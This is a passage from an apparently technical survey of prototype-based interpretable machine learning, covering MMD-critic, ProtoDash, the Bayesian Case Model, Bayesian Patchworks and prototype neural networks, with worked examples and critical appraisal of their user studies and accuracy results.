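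MMD-critic was also run on photographs of dog breeds from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Its criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. These choices are plausible, but that doesn't show that they help anyone.

The pilot study addressed that question more directly. In each trial, a participant saw six groups of related animals, such as the red fox and the kit fox, and assigned a new photograph to one of the groups. One of the four conditions showed all the images, 100 per species, and the other three showed smaller sets of equal size.

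| Images shown | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |
| Random sample | 55% | 1.31 |

Participants were most accurate with prototypes and criticisms, although they were slower than with prototypes alone. One participant said the criticisms made it easier to find the defining features of a group. The number of images was the same, so the higher accuracy can't come from seeing more of them.

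But the paper reports only four participants, and slides from a talk by Kim and colleagues give the number as three. Four people answering 18 scored questions each produce 72 answers, or 18 per condition on average, so the gap between 87.5 and 75 per cent is about two answers. The gap between prototypes and random images is about four answers, which is still very little evidence. Another NIPS reviewer noted that people might have done equally well with randomly chosen criticisms, which the study did not test. The study suggests only that criticisms are worth testing. Kim and colleagues called it preliminary and planned a larger one.

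### Importance weights in ProtoDash

MMD-critic gives every prototype the same weight. In the five-point example, the prototype at 5 stands for half the data, although it has only one example near it and the prototype at 2 has three. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, let the algorithm learn a weight w for each prototype along with the selection. Their method also minimizes MMD, which with weights amounts to maximizing:

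l(w) = Σⱼ wⱼμⱼ − ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here μⱼ is the average similarity of candidate j to the data. The weights cannot be negative. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2017) explained in a later version, *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights*, that a user would find a prototype with a negative weight confusing.

A plain greedy algorithm would have to work out the best weights for every candidate at every step. ProtoDash saves time by computing only the gradient for each candidate, which is how fast l would rise if that candidate's weight grew from zero:

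gⱼ = μⱼ − Σᵢ wᵢ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

It adds the candidate with the largest gradient and then recalculates all the weights. The gradient has the same form as the witness function, with the learned weights in place of 1/|S|. Each new prototype is therefore the candidate that the current prototypes most under-represent.

On the five points, the weights start at zero, so the gradients are the row sums divided by 5. The largest is 0.40, at 2, and the best weight for that prototype is also 0.40. The gradient at 3 then falls from 0.324 to 0.324 − 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.124, while the gradient at 5 stays at 0.212, so ProtoDash adds 5 with a weight of 0.21. The third choice is 9, with a weight of 0.20. MMD-critic would select the same three prototypes, but ProtoDash's weights also show that the prototype at 2 represents about twice as much of the data as either of the others. Gurumoorthy and colleagues suggested using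 the examples farthest from the prototypes, or those with the lowest weights, as criticisms.

ProtoDash works with any symmetric positive definite kernel, so the strict limit on similarities no longer applies, but its objective is only weakly submodular. This means that the gains from adding several examples separately sum to at least a fixed fraction γ of the gain from adding them together. (This γ is unrelated to the Gaussian kernel's.) The guarantee falls from 1 − 1/e to 1 − exp(−3cγ/4C), where c and C depend on the smallest and largest eigenvalues of parts of the kernel matrix. Similar examples make c small. A single pair with a similarity of 0.9 pushes the guarantee below 4 per cent of the best value, so it is of little use for real data. In the experiments, ProtoDash did almost as well as the slower greedy version.

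The prototypes can also come from one data set and represent another, if μⱼ measures each candidate's similarity to the points in the second set. Gurumoorthy and colleagues applied this to the customers of a large retailer, about 2 million of whom belonged to a loyalty programme. They selected some 1.5 million regular customers who best represented the members, and trained a model on both groups to predict spending. This model made smaller errors than one trained on all 80 million customers. Of the 100 regular customers with the highest weights, 83 joined the programme the following year. But the selected customers also visited the shop unusually often, so ranking customers by number of visits might have found many of the same people.

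Another experiment ranked 40 US health questionnaires by how well prototypes from each represented the others. The early-childhood questionnaire represented the income questionnaire best. Gurumoorthy and colleagues took this as a sign that early childhood affects income, but a match between two distributions cannot establish a cause.

*SPOT*, by Gurumoorthy, Jawanpuria and Mishra, replaces MMD with optimal transport, which measures the least total work needed to move the prototypes' weight to the data points, where work grows with distance. Greedy selection then has the full 63 per cent guarantee without the kernel conditions, and k-medoids is the special case in which the prototypes come from the same data they represent.

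Researchers disagree about whether learned weights help the reader. Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniPROT* that weighted prototypes are hard to interpret and that rare classes tend to receive low weights and poor prototypes. Their method uses optimal transport but gives every prototype equal weight. On image datasets with very uneven class sizes, it classified the rare classes more accurately than k-medoids did. This supports their point about rare classes, but they did not test whether people find equally weighted prototypes easier to understand.

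### From summarizing data to explaining a model

MMD-critic and ProtoDash summarize data. If they compare photographs by their pixels, they select the same examples whichever classifier is later trained on those photographs, so the selection can't explain the classifier. Explaining a classifier requires applying the method to its features or outputs. For example, prototypes chosen from all the photographs that a classifier labels "wolf" would show what it treats as a typical wolf, and the criticisms might include a husky in the snow.

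In the dog-breed experiment, Kim and colleagues represented each photograph by 2,048 numbers from a trained neural network, so a criticism was a picture unlike the prototypes in that network's latent space. *TraNCE* (2025) uses MMD-critic to find image regions that illustrate concepts, such as an eye or a mouth, in the feature maps of an image network. Both uses give post hoc explanations.

Some recent classifiers also use features from large pretrained models. In *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) used a vision transformer, a type of image network, without changing its weights. The transformer divides an endoscopy image into 196 patches and computes 384 features for each. They clustered the patches of each class to get 5 to 15 prototypes per class. The classifier compares each patch of a new image with these prototypes, translates the similarities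 into terms such as "low" and "high", and labels the image by a vote of its patches.

With a transformer pretrained on endoscopy images, the area under the ROC curve was within a few points of that of two standard classifiers trained on the same features. The gap was wider with a transformer pretrained on everyday photographs. One weakness of the prototypes as explanations is that a prototype of "abnormal" tissue may show healthy tissue or background, because in the classification tasks every patch of an abnormal image counts as abnormal during training.

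Much of the accuracy of such systems comes from the features. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) compared a linear classifier trained on the features of pretrained models with a much simpler rule that uses only the average feature vector of each class, which is not a real example. The simpler rule was 4.7 percentage points less accurate for vision models, 6.3 points less accurate for language models that predict the next word, and 12.1 points less accurate for language models that read text in both directions.

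Chanda and colleagues used prototypes for training instead of explanation. While training small language models such as Phi-3 on mathematics problems, they represented each problem by its gradient, the direction in which it would change the model's weights. They selected 64 prototypes from each batch of 128 problems and trained only on those. Phi-3's average score on six mathematics tests was 62.7 per cent, against 59.5 per cent with the full batches. These prototypes are typical of their batch in how they affect the weights, but they may not seem typical to a human reader.

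## The Bayesian Case Model

When a method shows a whole example as a prototype, the reader has to guess which of its features make it typical. Suppose the prototype for a group of recipes contains beer, garlic, onion, salt and chili powder. The group might be chili recipes, or it might be all recipes with garlic. Two years before MMD-critic, *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2014) proposed a method that selects the important features together with the prototype. The method, BCM, sorts unlabelled examples into clusters and describes each cluster by a prototype, which is one real example, and a subspace, which is the set of features that define the cluster.

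### Mixture models and latent Dirichlet allocation

BCM extends the mixture model, a statistical description of data from several groups when nobody has recorded which item belongs to which group. Each group has its own probabilities for the features. For example, a recipe might have a 90% chance of containing sugar if it belongs to one group, and an 80% chance of containing onion if it belongs to another. The model treats each item as if it were produced by picking a group at random and then drawing the item's features with that group's probabilities. Fitting the model means inferring the groups from the items.

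In an ordinary mixture model, each item comes from a single group. In *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) considered this too limiting for large collections of documents. In their model, LDA, each group is a topic with its own probability for every word, and each document has its own mixture of topics. An article about a football club's debts might be 70 per cent sport and 30 per cent finance. For each word, the model picks a topic in those proportions and then draws a word from that topic, regardless of word order.

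The proportions come from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. It has one positive parameter for each entry, and an entry's average value is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. With parameters of 8 and 2, the average list is 0.8 and 0.2. Large parameters keep the lists close to this average, while parameters well below 1 tend to produce lists in which one entry is close to 1.

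LDA describes a topic by its word probabilities, and readers usually see only the most probable words. Kim and colleagues argued that even specialists can struggle to interpret such a description when the probability is spread across many features. The top words may also never have appeared together in a real document.

### The generative process

BCM needs features with a limited number of possible values, such as colours or the presence of an ingredient, and the user has to set the number of clusters. Its imaginary process begins with the clusters. For each cluster:

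1. Draw a prototype from the data, with the same probability for every example.
2. Mark each feature as important with probability q. The important features form the subspace.
3. For each feature, draw the probabilities of its possible values from a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters that favour the prototype's value if the feature is important.

Then, for each example:

4. Draw mixture weights, the shares that the clusters have in this example, from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α.
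5. For each feature, pick a cluster according to the mixture weights, then draw the feature's value with that cluster's probabilities.

The first step only means that any example in the data could turn out to be a prototype. Read literally, the process is circular, because the first step draws prototypes from data that the last step generates, but in practice the data already exist.

The Dirichlet parameters in the third step come from a function g, which gives a number for each possible value v of a feature:

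g(v) = λ(1 + c) if the feature is important and v is the prototype's value

g(v) = λ otherwise

The constant c sets how closely a cluster's members tend to match its prototype on important features. Suppose λ is 1, c is 50, and a face can be green, orange or yellow. If the prototype is green and colour is important, the parameters are 51, 1 and 1. Green then has an expected probability of 51/53, or about 96 per cent, and the other colours have about 2 per cent each. If colour is unimportant, all three parameters are 1 and each colour has an expected probability of one third.

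One third is only an average, however. With three parameters of 1, every list of three probabilities is equally likely, and the largest probability averages 61 per cent. Most members of a cluster can therefore share a colour even though colour is not in the subspace, for example when most are orange and the prototype is green.

The fifth step picks a cluster separately for each feature, so one example can combine parts of several prototypes. Kim and colleagues described a film viewer whose record combines the horror films of a typical horror fan with the action films of a typical action fan. When α is small, nearly all of an example's features come from one cluster.

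Kim and colleagues illustrated the output with 240 drawings of smiley faces. Colour and face shape defined the first cluster, colour and eye shape the second, and eyes and mouth the third. For the first cluster, LDA's output was the most probable feature values, with probabilities of 0.26, 0.23 and 0.12. BCM's output was a picture of a green square face and a note that colour and shape were important. The picture and note are easier to read, but the example does not test the method, because they generated the faces from BCM itself.

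They also argued that LDA treats features as independent, so it could produce a face whose eyes and nose overlap, whereas BCM would usually copy a workable combination from a prototype. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because BCM also draws each feature separately once a cluster's probabilities are fixed. BCM still has an advantage because the values it makes more likely all come from one real example, so they can at least occur together.

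### Inference by repeated guessing

Only the examples are known. The prototypes, the subspaces and the cluster assigned to each feature of each example have to be inferred, and there are too many possible combinations to check every one.

BCM uses Gibbs sampling, which starts with a guess for every unknown and then updates them one at a time. For each unknown, the algorithm calculates the probability of every possible value, given the data and the current guesses for the other unknowns, and picks a value at random with those probabilities. Over many rounds, combinations that explain the data well come up more often. BCM's sampler is called collapsed because it averages over all possible values of the mixture weights and feature probabilities instead of sampling them. Both can be calculated afterwards from simple counts.

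To re-guess which cluster produced the colour of a green face, the algorithm gives each cluster a score:

score = (a + the face's other features in the cluster) × (g(green) + green faces in the cluster) / (sum of g + all faces in the cluster)

Here a is a small constant that depends on α, and a face counts as "in the cluster" if the cluster currently accounts for its colour. Suppose a is 0.1, cluster A accounts for two of the face's other features, and cluster B accounts for one. Colour is important in both clusters. A has a green prototype and 18 green faces out of 20, while B has an orange prototype and 1 green face out of 20. A's score is 2.1 × 69/73 = 1.98 and B's is 1.1 × 2/73 = 0.03, so the algorithm picks A with a probability of 98.5 per cent.

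To update its guess of a subspace, the algorithm compares how well the cluster's values fit the two versions of g. Suppose a cluster with a green prototype accounts for the colours of three faces, and q is 0.5. If all three are green, the probability that colour is important is 90 per cent. If one is orange, the probability falls to 34 per cent.

Re-guessing a prototype means looking for an example whose feature values are common in the cluster. Only the important features affect the choice, because g does not depend on the prototype's values for the others. A green square face with a very unusual mouth is as good a prototype as any other green square face, and Kim and colleagues break such ties arbitrarily. A BCM prototype is typical only within its subspace, so a reader who sees it without the subspace could mistake an accidental detail for a typical one.

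On images of handwritten digits, the subspaces changed during sampling. At first they consisted mainly of pixels near the border, where nearly every image is blank. Later they shifted to pixels that define the digit, including some that should be blank. For example, the empty area on the left of a 7 distinguishes it from a 9, which has part of its loop there.

One cluster was less successful than the conference paper suggests. Kim and colleagues presented it as an example of BCM learning to separate 3s from 5s, but Kim's thesis, *Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Human Machine Collaboration* (2015), described it as containing both digits. Mistakes like this are hard to rule out, because Gibbs sampling is guaranteed to give the right probabilities only after infinitely many rounds, and two runs can end with different clusters.

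### Accuracy compared with LDA

BCM produces clusters, so it needs an extra step to predict a class. Kim and colleagues trained a support vector machine to predict the class labels from each example's mixture weights. They did the same with LDA and compared the two methods on handwritten digits and newsgroup messages.

BCM was more accurate than LDA on samples of the same size. With 70 images of each digit, it classified 77 per cent correctly, about the same as the 76 per cent that LDA reached with the full data set. The test was meant to check whether adding prototypes and subspaces made the mixture model less accurate, and it did not. Both figures are low for handwritten digits. Even with plain Euclidean distance, the nearest-neighbour rule classifies about 94 per cent of the postal digits correctly. One reason for the gap is that the support vector machine receives ten numbers for each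 image, one for each cluster, instead of 256 pixels.

Kim and colleagues also measured accuracy without the support vector machine by giving each image the label of its cluster's prototype. This method was about 70 per cent accurate on the digits. But they began the sampling with half of the labels correct, which is impossible with unlabelled data, so the clusters might be worse in ordinary use.

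### The recipe study

A separate experiment with 24 participants tested whether the prototypes help people. Each participant assigned each of 16 new recipes, described only by its ingredients, to one of four to six groups. In half of the questions, a BCM prototype represented each group. In the other half, a list of LDA's most probable ingredients represented each group, with as many ingredients as the matching prototype. Half of the participants began with BCM and half with LDA.

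| | BCM prototype | LDA top ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 192 | 192 |
| Correct answers | 85.9% | 71.3% |

This is a difference of 28 answers, which is far more convincing than the two answers that separated prototypes with criticisms from prototypes alone in the MMD-critic pilot. Kim and colleagues also gave LDA a fair chance by rerunning it from different starting points until its groups were recognizable. Their significance test is a little crude. The reported statistic, 12.15, is what results from treating all 384 answers as independent, although each participant gave 16.

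Participants took about 32 seconds per question with either method and did not prefer one to the other. Kim and colleagues concluded that participants did not realize they had done better with BCM. If so, asking users which explanation they prefer is a poor way to find out which one helps them more.

The participants saw the prototypes without their subspaces, so the study did not test the part of BCM that sets it apart from other prototype methods. The prototype for one group was a "Generic chili recipe" with ten ingredients, of which beer, chili powder and tomato made up the subspace. Participants would have seen all ten ingredients with those three unmarked. They may have done well simply because a real recipe is easier to recognize than a list of frequent ingredients. In that case a medoid, or even a random recipe from each group, might have worked nearly as well, but the study included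 neither.

### Features, clusters and class labels

BCM loses some information because it needs discrete features. For the digits, Kim and colleagues sorted the 256 levels of grey into seven bins, and the basic version of g treats neighbouring bins as being as different as black and white. Kim and colleagues suggested a variant that counts any value within a chosen distance of the prototype's value as a match. This would help with measurements such as blood pressure but adds another setting.

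The user also has to choose the number of clusters, which can greatly affect accuracy. *Bayesian Patchworks* (Moghaddass and Rudin, 2018) applied BCM to heart disease records. With α at 0.01, accuracy was 80 per cent with four clusters and 63 per cent with eight; with α at 1, it was 82 and 78 per cent. Kim and colleagues noted that a more flexible mixture model could infer the number of clusters from the data. *CliPS* (2026) takes this kind of approach for Bayesian mixtures in general, distinguishing the number of components the user specifies from the number the data fill.

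In her thesis, Kim proposed using several prototypes for a cluster, chosen to differ from each other, when a single example describes it badly. She also suggested replacing Gibbs sampling with methods that might handle large data sets better.

A more basic limitation is that BCM ignores the class labels when it forms clusters. It might sort heart patients by age and sex, with sick and healthy people in every cluster. The mixture weights would then give the support vector machine little information for separating sick from healthy patients, and a prototype would do little to explain why a patient received a diagnosis. Even when the clusters match the classes well, the prototypes and subspaces explain only the mixture weights, not how the support vector machine turns those weights into a class.

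### Letting users edit the clusters

There are often several equally good ways to cluster the same data. A shop could group its customers by what they buy or by where they live, and the data don't show which grouping is more useful. Kim, Glassman and colleagues (2015) presented *iBCM*, an interactive version of BCM in which users can change the result. A user can choose a different example as a cluster's prototype, or mark a feature as important or unimportant, and has to state how confident she is.

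If she is "very confident" about a feature, the program fixes it as she specified. If she is only "somewhat confident" that it is important, the program raises the prior probability q for that feature in that cluster. It multiplies the normal value of 0.8 by a constant above 1 and caps the result at 1. Sampling can still mark the feature as unimportant if the constant is below 1.25. At 1.25 or above, q reaches 1 and the feature always counts as important.

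For every example whose value on the edited feature matches, the program next assigns that value to the cluster. It then shuffles the other assignments and restarts the sampling from there. This makes the new clusters more likely to be close to what the user wanted. If the data still point to a different subspace, the program reports the conflict and suggests repeating the edit with high confidence.

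In one experiment, 24 participants each chose a way of grouping a set of coloured and patterned shapes. They then rated how well BCM's clusters matched this choice, edited the clusters until they were satisfied, and rated them again. The ratings rose in all eight versions of the task, which is unsurprising because BCM had picked one of several equally good groupings without knowing which one the participant preferred. The reported statistics also contain an error, since all eight z-values are near 6.1, but the test that Kim and colleagues name cannot give a z above √24 (about 4.9) with 24 pairs of ratings.

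Kim's thesis describes a more realistic trial with 12 people who had taught introductory Python. They had ten minutes per assignment to use groups of student programs to list the approaches students had taken. The features were keywords such as "while" and standardized variable names. For comparison, the teachers also used ordinary BCM with a button that displayed a new grouping from another random start.

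The teachers rated the interactive version as more helpful for exploring the full range of solutions and for identifying important features. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether they had seen more types of solution. The results are ratings and comments and do not measure how complete the lists were, so they show that the teachers liked having control but not that they found more. One teacher reported having "fewer insights (but I was more sure of them)" with the ordinary version. In an earlier pilot with three teachers, a single program that did not fit its group was enough to cause confusion.

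### Predicting from past cases with Bayesian Patchworks

Moghaddass and Rudin wanted a model that predicts a patient's diagnosis from the same past cases it shows as the explanation. Bayesian Patchworks treats each new patient as a combination of parts of several earlier patients, called neighbours. A man with a heart condition and a hip injury might share heart-related features with one neighbour and hip-related features with another. In BCM, by contrast, each feature comes from one of a few prototypes, and everyone in a cluster shares the same subspace.

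The model has an indicator for whether past patient b is a neighbour of new patient i, and another for whether each feature of b is relevant to i. Two sums then replace BCM's function g:

g(v) = λ₀ + λ × (number of neighbours who have value v on a relevant feature)

h(m) = μ₀ + μ × (number of neighbours in class m)

The first sum gives the Dirichlet parameters for the values of one feature, and the second gives those for the patient's class. The neighbours therefore vote on the diagnosis. With the settings used in the experiments, μ₀ = 0.001 and μ = 1, three neighbours with heart disease and one without give an expected probability of heart disease of 75 per cent.

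In a second version, a neighbour's vote counts once for each of its relevant features. If each of the three sick neighbours has two relevant features and the healthy one has eight, the sums are about 6 and 8, and the probability of heart disease falls to 43 per cent. This version was usually slightly more accurate. Moghaddass and Rudin compared it with other methods on three medical data sets:

| Accuracy (%) | Heart disease | Breast cancer recurrence | Hospital readmission |
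|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Patchworks, weighted votes | 84 | 79 | 75.4 |
| BCM, 4 clusters, α = 1 | 82 | 75 | 76.8 |
| BCM, 8 clusters, α = 1 | 78 | 77 | 77.3 |
| Logistic regression | 82 | 77 | 75.9 |
| 30 nearest neighbours | 83 | 76 | 62.3 |
| Random forest, 100 trees | 83 | 78 | 83.1 |

The first two data sets had only 274 and 162 patients, and the accuracy of Bayesian Patchworks varied by about 7 points between different parts of each data set, so most of the differences between methods there mean little. Moghaddass and Rudin argued that interpretability should decide between methods that predict about equally well, and did not claim that theirs predicted better than the others. Their argument is reasonable for heart disease and breast cancer. On readmission, however, the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was almost 8 points better, so a hospital would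 have to weigh the explanations from Bayesian Patchworks against that difference.

The readmission results do support comparing patients on selected features. The nearest-neighbour rule weighs all 19 features equally, and its best result with any number of neighbours was 67.3 per cent, about 8 points below Bayesian Patchworks. Using the diagnoses to choose the neighbours helped much less. When Moghaddass and Rudin chose the neighbours from the features alone and used the diagnoses only for the vote, accuracy fell by about 2 points on heart disease and hardly changed on breast cancer.

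The neighbours' votes produce the prediction, so they also explain it, and no support vector machine is needed. But there can be many neighbours. In the heart disease and breast cancer experiments, each of 80 past patients had a prior probability of one half of being a neighbour, which makes about 40 neighbours for every new patient. The sample explanations show only the four most influential, so a doctor who reads them sees only part of the vote. In one breast cancer example, one of the four had a different outcome from the patient.

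Bayesian Patchworks is also slow to train and uses a lot of memory, since it needs an indicator for every combination of new patient, past patient and feature. Moghaddass and Rudin recommended it for small data sets, such as clinical trials, records of rare diseases or one physician's case files.

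## The first neural version: prototypes of whole inputs

The Bayesian Case Model and Bayesian Patchworks compare cases on features that people have already defined, such as ingredients or symptoms. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced a neural network that learns its features and prototypes together from images. Each prototype is a vector that stands for a whole image. It need not match any training image, so a separate part of the network turns it into a picture people can view.

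### From an image to a class

The main test used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. An encoder with four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, reduces the 784 pixel values to 40 numbers between 0 and 1, the image's coordinates in the latent space. The prototype layer holds 15 vectors of the same length and computes the squared Euclidean distance from the image's coordinates to each of them. A weight matrix then gives each of the ten digits a score, a weighted sum of the 15 distances. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. For one image of a 6, the three closest prototypes all looked like 6s, and the network gave the digit 6 a probability of 99.99 per cent.

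A decoder reverses the encoder, turning 40 numbers into a picture. The encoder and decoder together form an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reproduce it. Since the prototypes lie in the same space as the encoded images, the decoder can turn them into pictures too. On MNIST, most of these pictures were sharp and looked like real handwriting. Three of the 15 prototypes were 6s with differently shaped loops.

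The network was new in that it learned the distance together with the prototypes. Bien and Tibshirani had to use a distance that engineers had designed for handwriting. In the network, each training step adjusts both the encoder and the prototype vectors, so images that belong together move closer to each other and to a suitable prototype. Designers therefore don't have to list which differences the distance should ignore, but they also have no record of which ones it does ignore.

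### Two terms that keep the prototypes realistic

The training loss has four terms:

L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

E is the usual classification loss. R is the average squared difference between each image and the decoder's copy of it. The other two concern the prototypes pⱼ and the encoded training images f(xᵢ):

R₁ = (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖pⱼ − f(xᵢ)‖²

R₂ = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖f(xᵢ) − pⱼ‖²

R₁ is the average squared distance from each of the m prototypes to its nearest image, and R₂ is the average squared distance from each of the n images to its nearest prototype. On the digits, Li and colleagues set all three λ's to 0.05. To save time, they looked for each prototype's nearest image only within the current batch of 250.

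The two terms sound alike but prevent different failures. Suppose four encoded images lie on a line at 1, 2, 8 and 9:

| Prototypes | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 21.25 |
| 1.5, 8.5 and 20 | 40.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 and 8.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first set would be acceptable under R₁ alone, although half of the images have no prototype nearby. With only R₂, the second set would be acceptable too, even though nothing lies near the prototype at 20 and the decoder has never been trained to decode points from that region.

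Li and colleagues observed both failures when they trained the network to sort computer-rendered images of cars into 11 classes by viewing angle. Without R₁, the decoded prototypes did not look like real images, whether or not R₂ was present. With R₁ but not R₂, they looked like cars, but some were nearly identical and the set did not represent all the data.

With both terms, the cars looked realistic and all had the same average colour. Li and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to ignore colour when predicting the angle. That is plausible, but the images alone don't show it. With only 11 prototypes for 1,859 training images, R₂ pulls each prototype towards the middle of a large group of differently coloured cars. A prototype could therefore decode to an average colour even if the encoder preserved colour information.

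### Accuracy on digits, cars and clothes

Li and colleagues compared the digit and car networks with ordinary networks of similar size. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, they used others' published results for networks of similar complexity.

| Test accuracy (%) | Prototype network | Ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.22 | 99.23 |
| Car angles | 93.5 | 94.2 |
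| Fashion-MNIST | 89.95 | 87.6–92.5 |

The differences amount to one test image out of 10,000 on digits and one out of 154 on cars, so the prototype layer had almost no effect on accuracy. This supports Rudin's claim that an interpretable model is often available with little loss of accuracy, but these are easy problems. The images are small, each shows one object, and even the nearest-neighbour rule does well on digits.

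### Deciding by elimination

The weights change how to interpret the network's decisions. Most of a prototype's weights are small, but the one for the class it resembles is usually strongly negative. The table below uses the published weights for three of the 15 prototypes and three of the ten digits, with made-up distances for an image of a 6. Each contribution is a distance multiplied by a weight.

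| Prototype | Squared distance | Score for 0 | Score for 6 | Score for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like 0 | 1 | −25.66 | +1.82 | +3.98 |
| Looks like 6 | 0.1 | −0.02 | −1.12 | +0.05 |
| Looks like 8 | 1 | −0.07 | +3.11 | −20.45 |
| Total | | −25.75 | 3.81 | −16.42 |

The 6 scores highest because the image is far from the 0 and the 8, which rules those classes out. The closest prototype contributes least, and its contribution to the 6 is slightly negative. If the image matched it perfectly, the distance would be zero and the prototype would add nothing to any score. Li and colleagues describe the process similarly, saying that prototypes the image does not resemble lower the score of every class but the right one.

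If each class had one prototype, with a weight of −1 for that class and 0 for the others, the class with the closest prototype would get the highest score, as in the nearest-prototype rule. Li and colleagues mention this special case, but they let the network learn its weights, and the learned weights don't follow that rule. For example, each unit of distance from the 8 prototype adds 7.77 to the score for 1, so an image can score higher as a 1 by being unlike an 8. The three prototypes for the digit 6 all have weights of about −11 for that class, so a 6 in one style of handwriting loses points for its distance from the other two styles, which the nearest-prototype rule would ignore.

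So "it looks like this 6" only partly explains the decision. A full explanation would list 15 distances and 150 weights. A user can inspect all of these numbers, which are far fewer than in an ordinary network, but there are too many to take in at a glance.

### Constraining the weights

Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, found a related problem in later prototype networks. If nothing limits the weights, a prototype that barely resembles the input can affect the classification more than one that resembles it closely. In their example, PIPNet, a network that compares parts of photographs, mistook a fish crow for a raven. The most similar prototype, a patch of feathers, correctly indicated a fish crow, but a less similar one, a hooked beak, had a larger weight.

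Their repair treats evidence from absence as a proper part of the model. It builds on an earlier method called classification-by-components, in which several classes can share a prototype. Each prototype k has a detection probability dₖ, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 with distance. The score of a class is:

p = Σₖ [uₖdₖ + vₖ(1 − dₖ)]

Here uₖ is the class's weight for the presence of prototype k, and vₖ is its weight for the absence of that prototype. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1 for each class. Suppose the class 6 has a weight of 0.6 for the presence of a 6-like prototype and 0.4 for the absence of a 0-like one. If an image has detection probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 for these prototypes, its score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.86. A reader can see that 0.54 of this comes from the presence of the 6-like prototype and 0.32 from the absence of the 0-like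 one. No class can score above 1, so the scores are comparable across classes.

On photographs of 200 bird species, replacing PIPNet's last layer with this one raised accuracy from 84.3 to 87.8 per cent. When Saralajew and colleagues allowed only evidence from presence, accuracy fell to 28.6 per cent, and they credited the gain to reasoning from absence. But PIPNet uses no evidence from absence and still reaches 84.3 per cent, so the drop must come at least partly from forcing the weights to add up to 1. The constraint also lowered accuracy in a simpler test on MNIST digits without an encoder, where the new method reached 87.4 per cent and a similar network with free weights reached 92.2 per cent.

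The fix applies only to the last step. Saralajew and colleagues call it misleading to describe any prototype network with a deep encoder as interpretable, because nobody can say why the encoder puts two images close together. They argue that such a network is at best partially interpretable. Li and colleagues were also fairly modest, writing that their model lets people "partially trace the path of classification".

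### What a decoded picture shows

The decoder plays no part in classification, so removing it after training would not change any prediction. The distances and weights are a built-in explanation because the network uses them to classify. The pictures are the decoder's reconstructions of the prototype vectors and can misrepresent them.

One problem is that the picture may not show a real case, because R₁ encourages each prototype to lie near a training image but does not force it to coincide with one. The clothing prototypes, for example, lacked stripes and other details of real garments.

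Natural photographs are harder to decode than digits. If the encoded vector for a bird photograph doesn't specify where each feather lies, a decoder trained on squared error minimizes its error by drawing a blurry average of the possibilities. A more powerful image generator could draw sharp feathers, but their details wouldn't come from the vector. Li and colleagues had raised a similar objection to post hoc pictures of what a network responds to, since these mix the network's computation with outside assumptions. ProtoPNet avoids the problem by using projection to tie each prototype to a real patch of a training image.

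Even a sharp, realistic picture of a prototype can mislead readers about which class it represents. García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, trained a network with four successive prototype layers to tell the digit 0 from all other digits. They copied the last layer's four prototypes into a network with a single prototype layer, like Li's, froze them and trained the rest. The new network was 99.83 per cent accurate. One of its prototypes decoded to a clear 0, and the 12 test images closest to it were all 0s, but its weights tied it more strongly to the class "other digits".

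This is a single case on an easy data set, and it is unusual because training could not move the frozen prototypes. The association was also weak. García-Cuesta and colleagues converted the weights into percentages and got 66 per cent for "other", which corresponds to a difference of only about 0.7 between the two weights. In Li's digit network, the weights for the matching class mostly lie between −9 and −26, although the two latent spaces may have different scales. The other three prototypes could easily have outweighed this one, and the network classified the 12 nearby 0s correctly.

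But Li's own network, whose prototypes were free to move, contains a milder example. One of its prototypes looks like a 2 but has a weight of −2.69 for the 2, −4.14 for the 8 and −4.82 for the 7. Li and colleagues suggested that the three classes share it, because removing its tail would make it look like a 7 and joining two of its ends would make it look like an 8. A user who saw only the picture would take it as evidence about 2s.

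García-Cuesta and colleagues also tried freezing random vectors as prototypes. Accuracy was about the same, and the vectors still decoded to sharp digits. This is possible because the encoder can learn to place images around any set of points. A convincing decoded image is therefore no evidence that training found a good position for the prototype.

### Class averages and stored neighbours

*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017), from the same year as Li's network, uses a simpler kind of prototype. The network encodes each example as a vector, and the prototype of a class is the average of its examples' vectors. Snell and colleagues wanted to recognize new classes from a handful of examples each. The network computes class probabilities for a new image with a softmax over the negative squared distances from the image's vector to the prototypes. They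 trained it on thousands of small practice problems, each with a random choice of classes and examples.

On small colour photographs from five new classes, classification by prototype was 49.4 per cent accurate with one example per class and 68.2 per cent with five. Nearest neighbours in the latent space of an ordinary classifier reached 28.9 and 49.8 per cent. But these prototypes are not meant to explain anything. Training does not pull them towards real images, the model has no decoder, and each class has exactly one prototype.

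Snell and colleagues also showed that their rule is an ordinary linear classifier in the latent space. For an encoded image z and a prototype c:

−‖z − c‖² = −z·z + 2c·z − c·c

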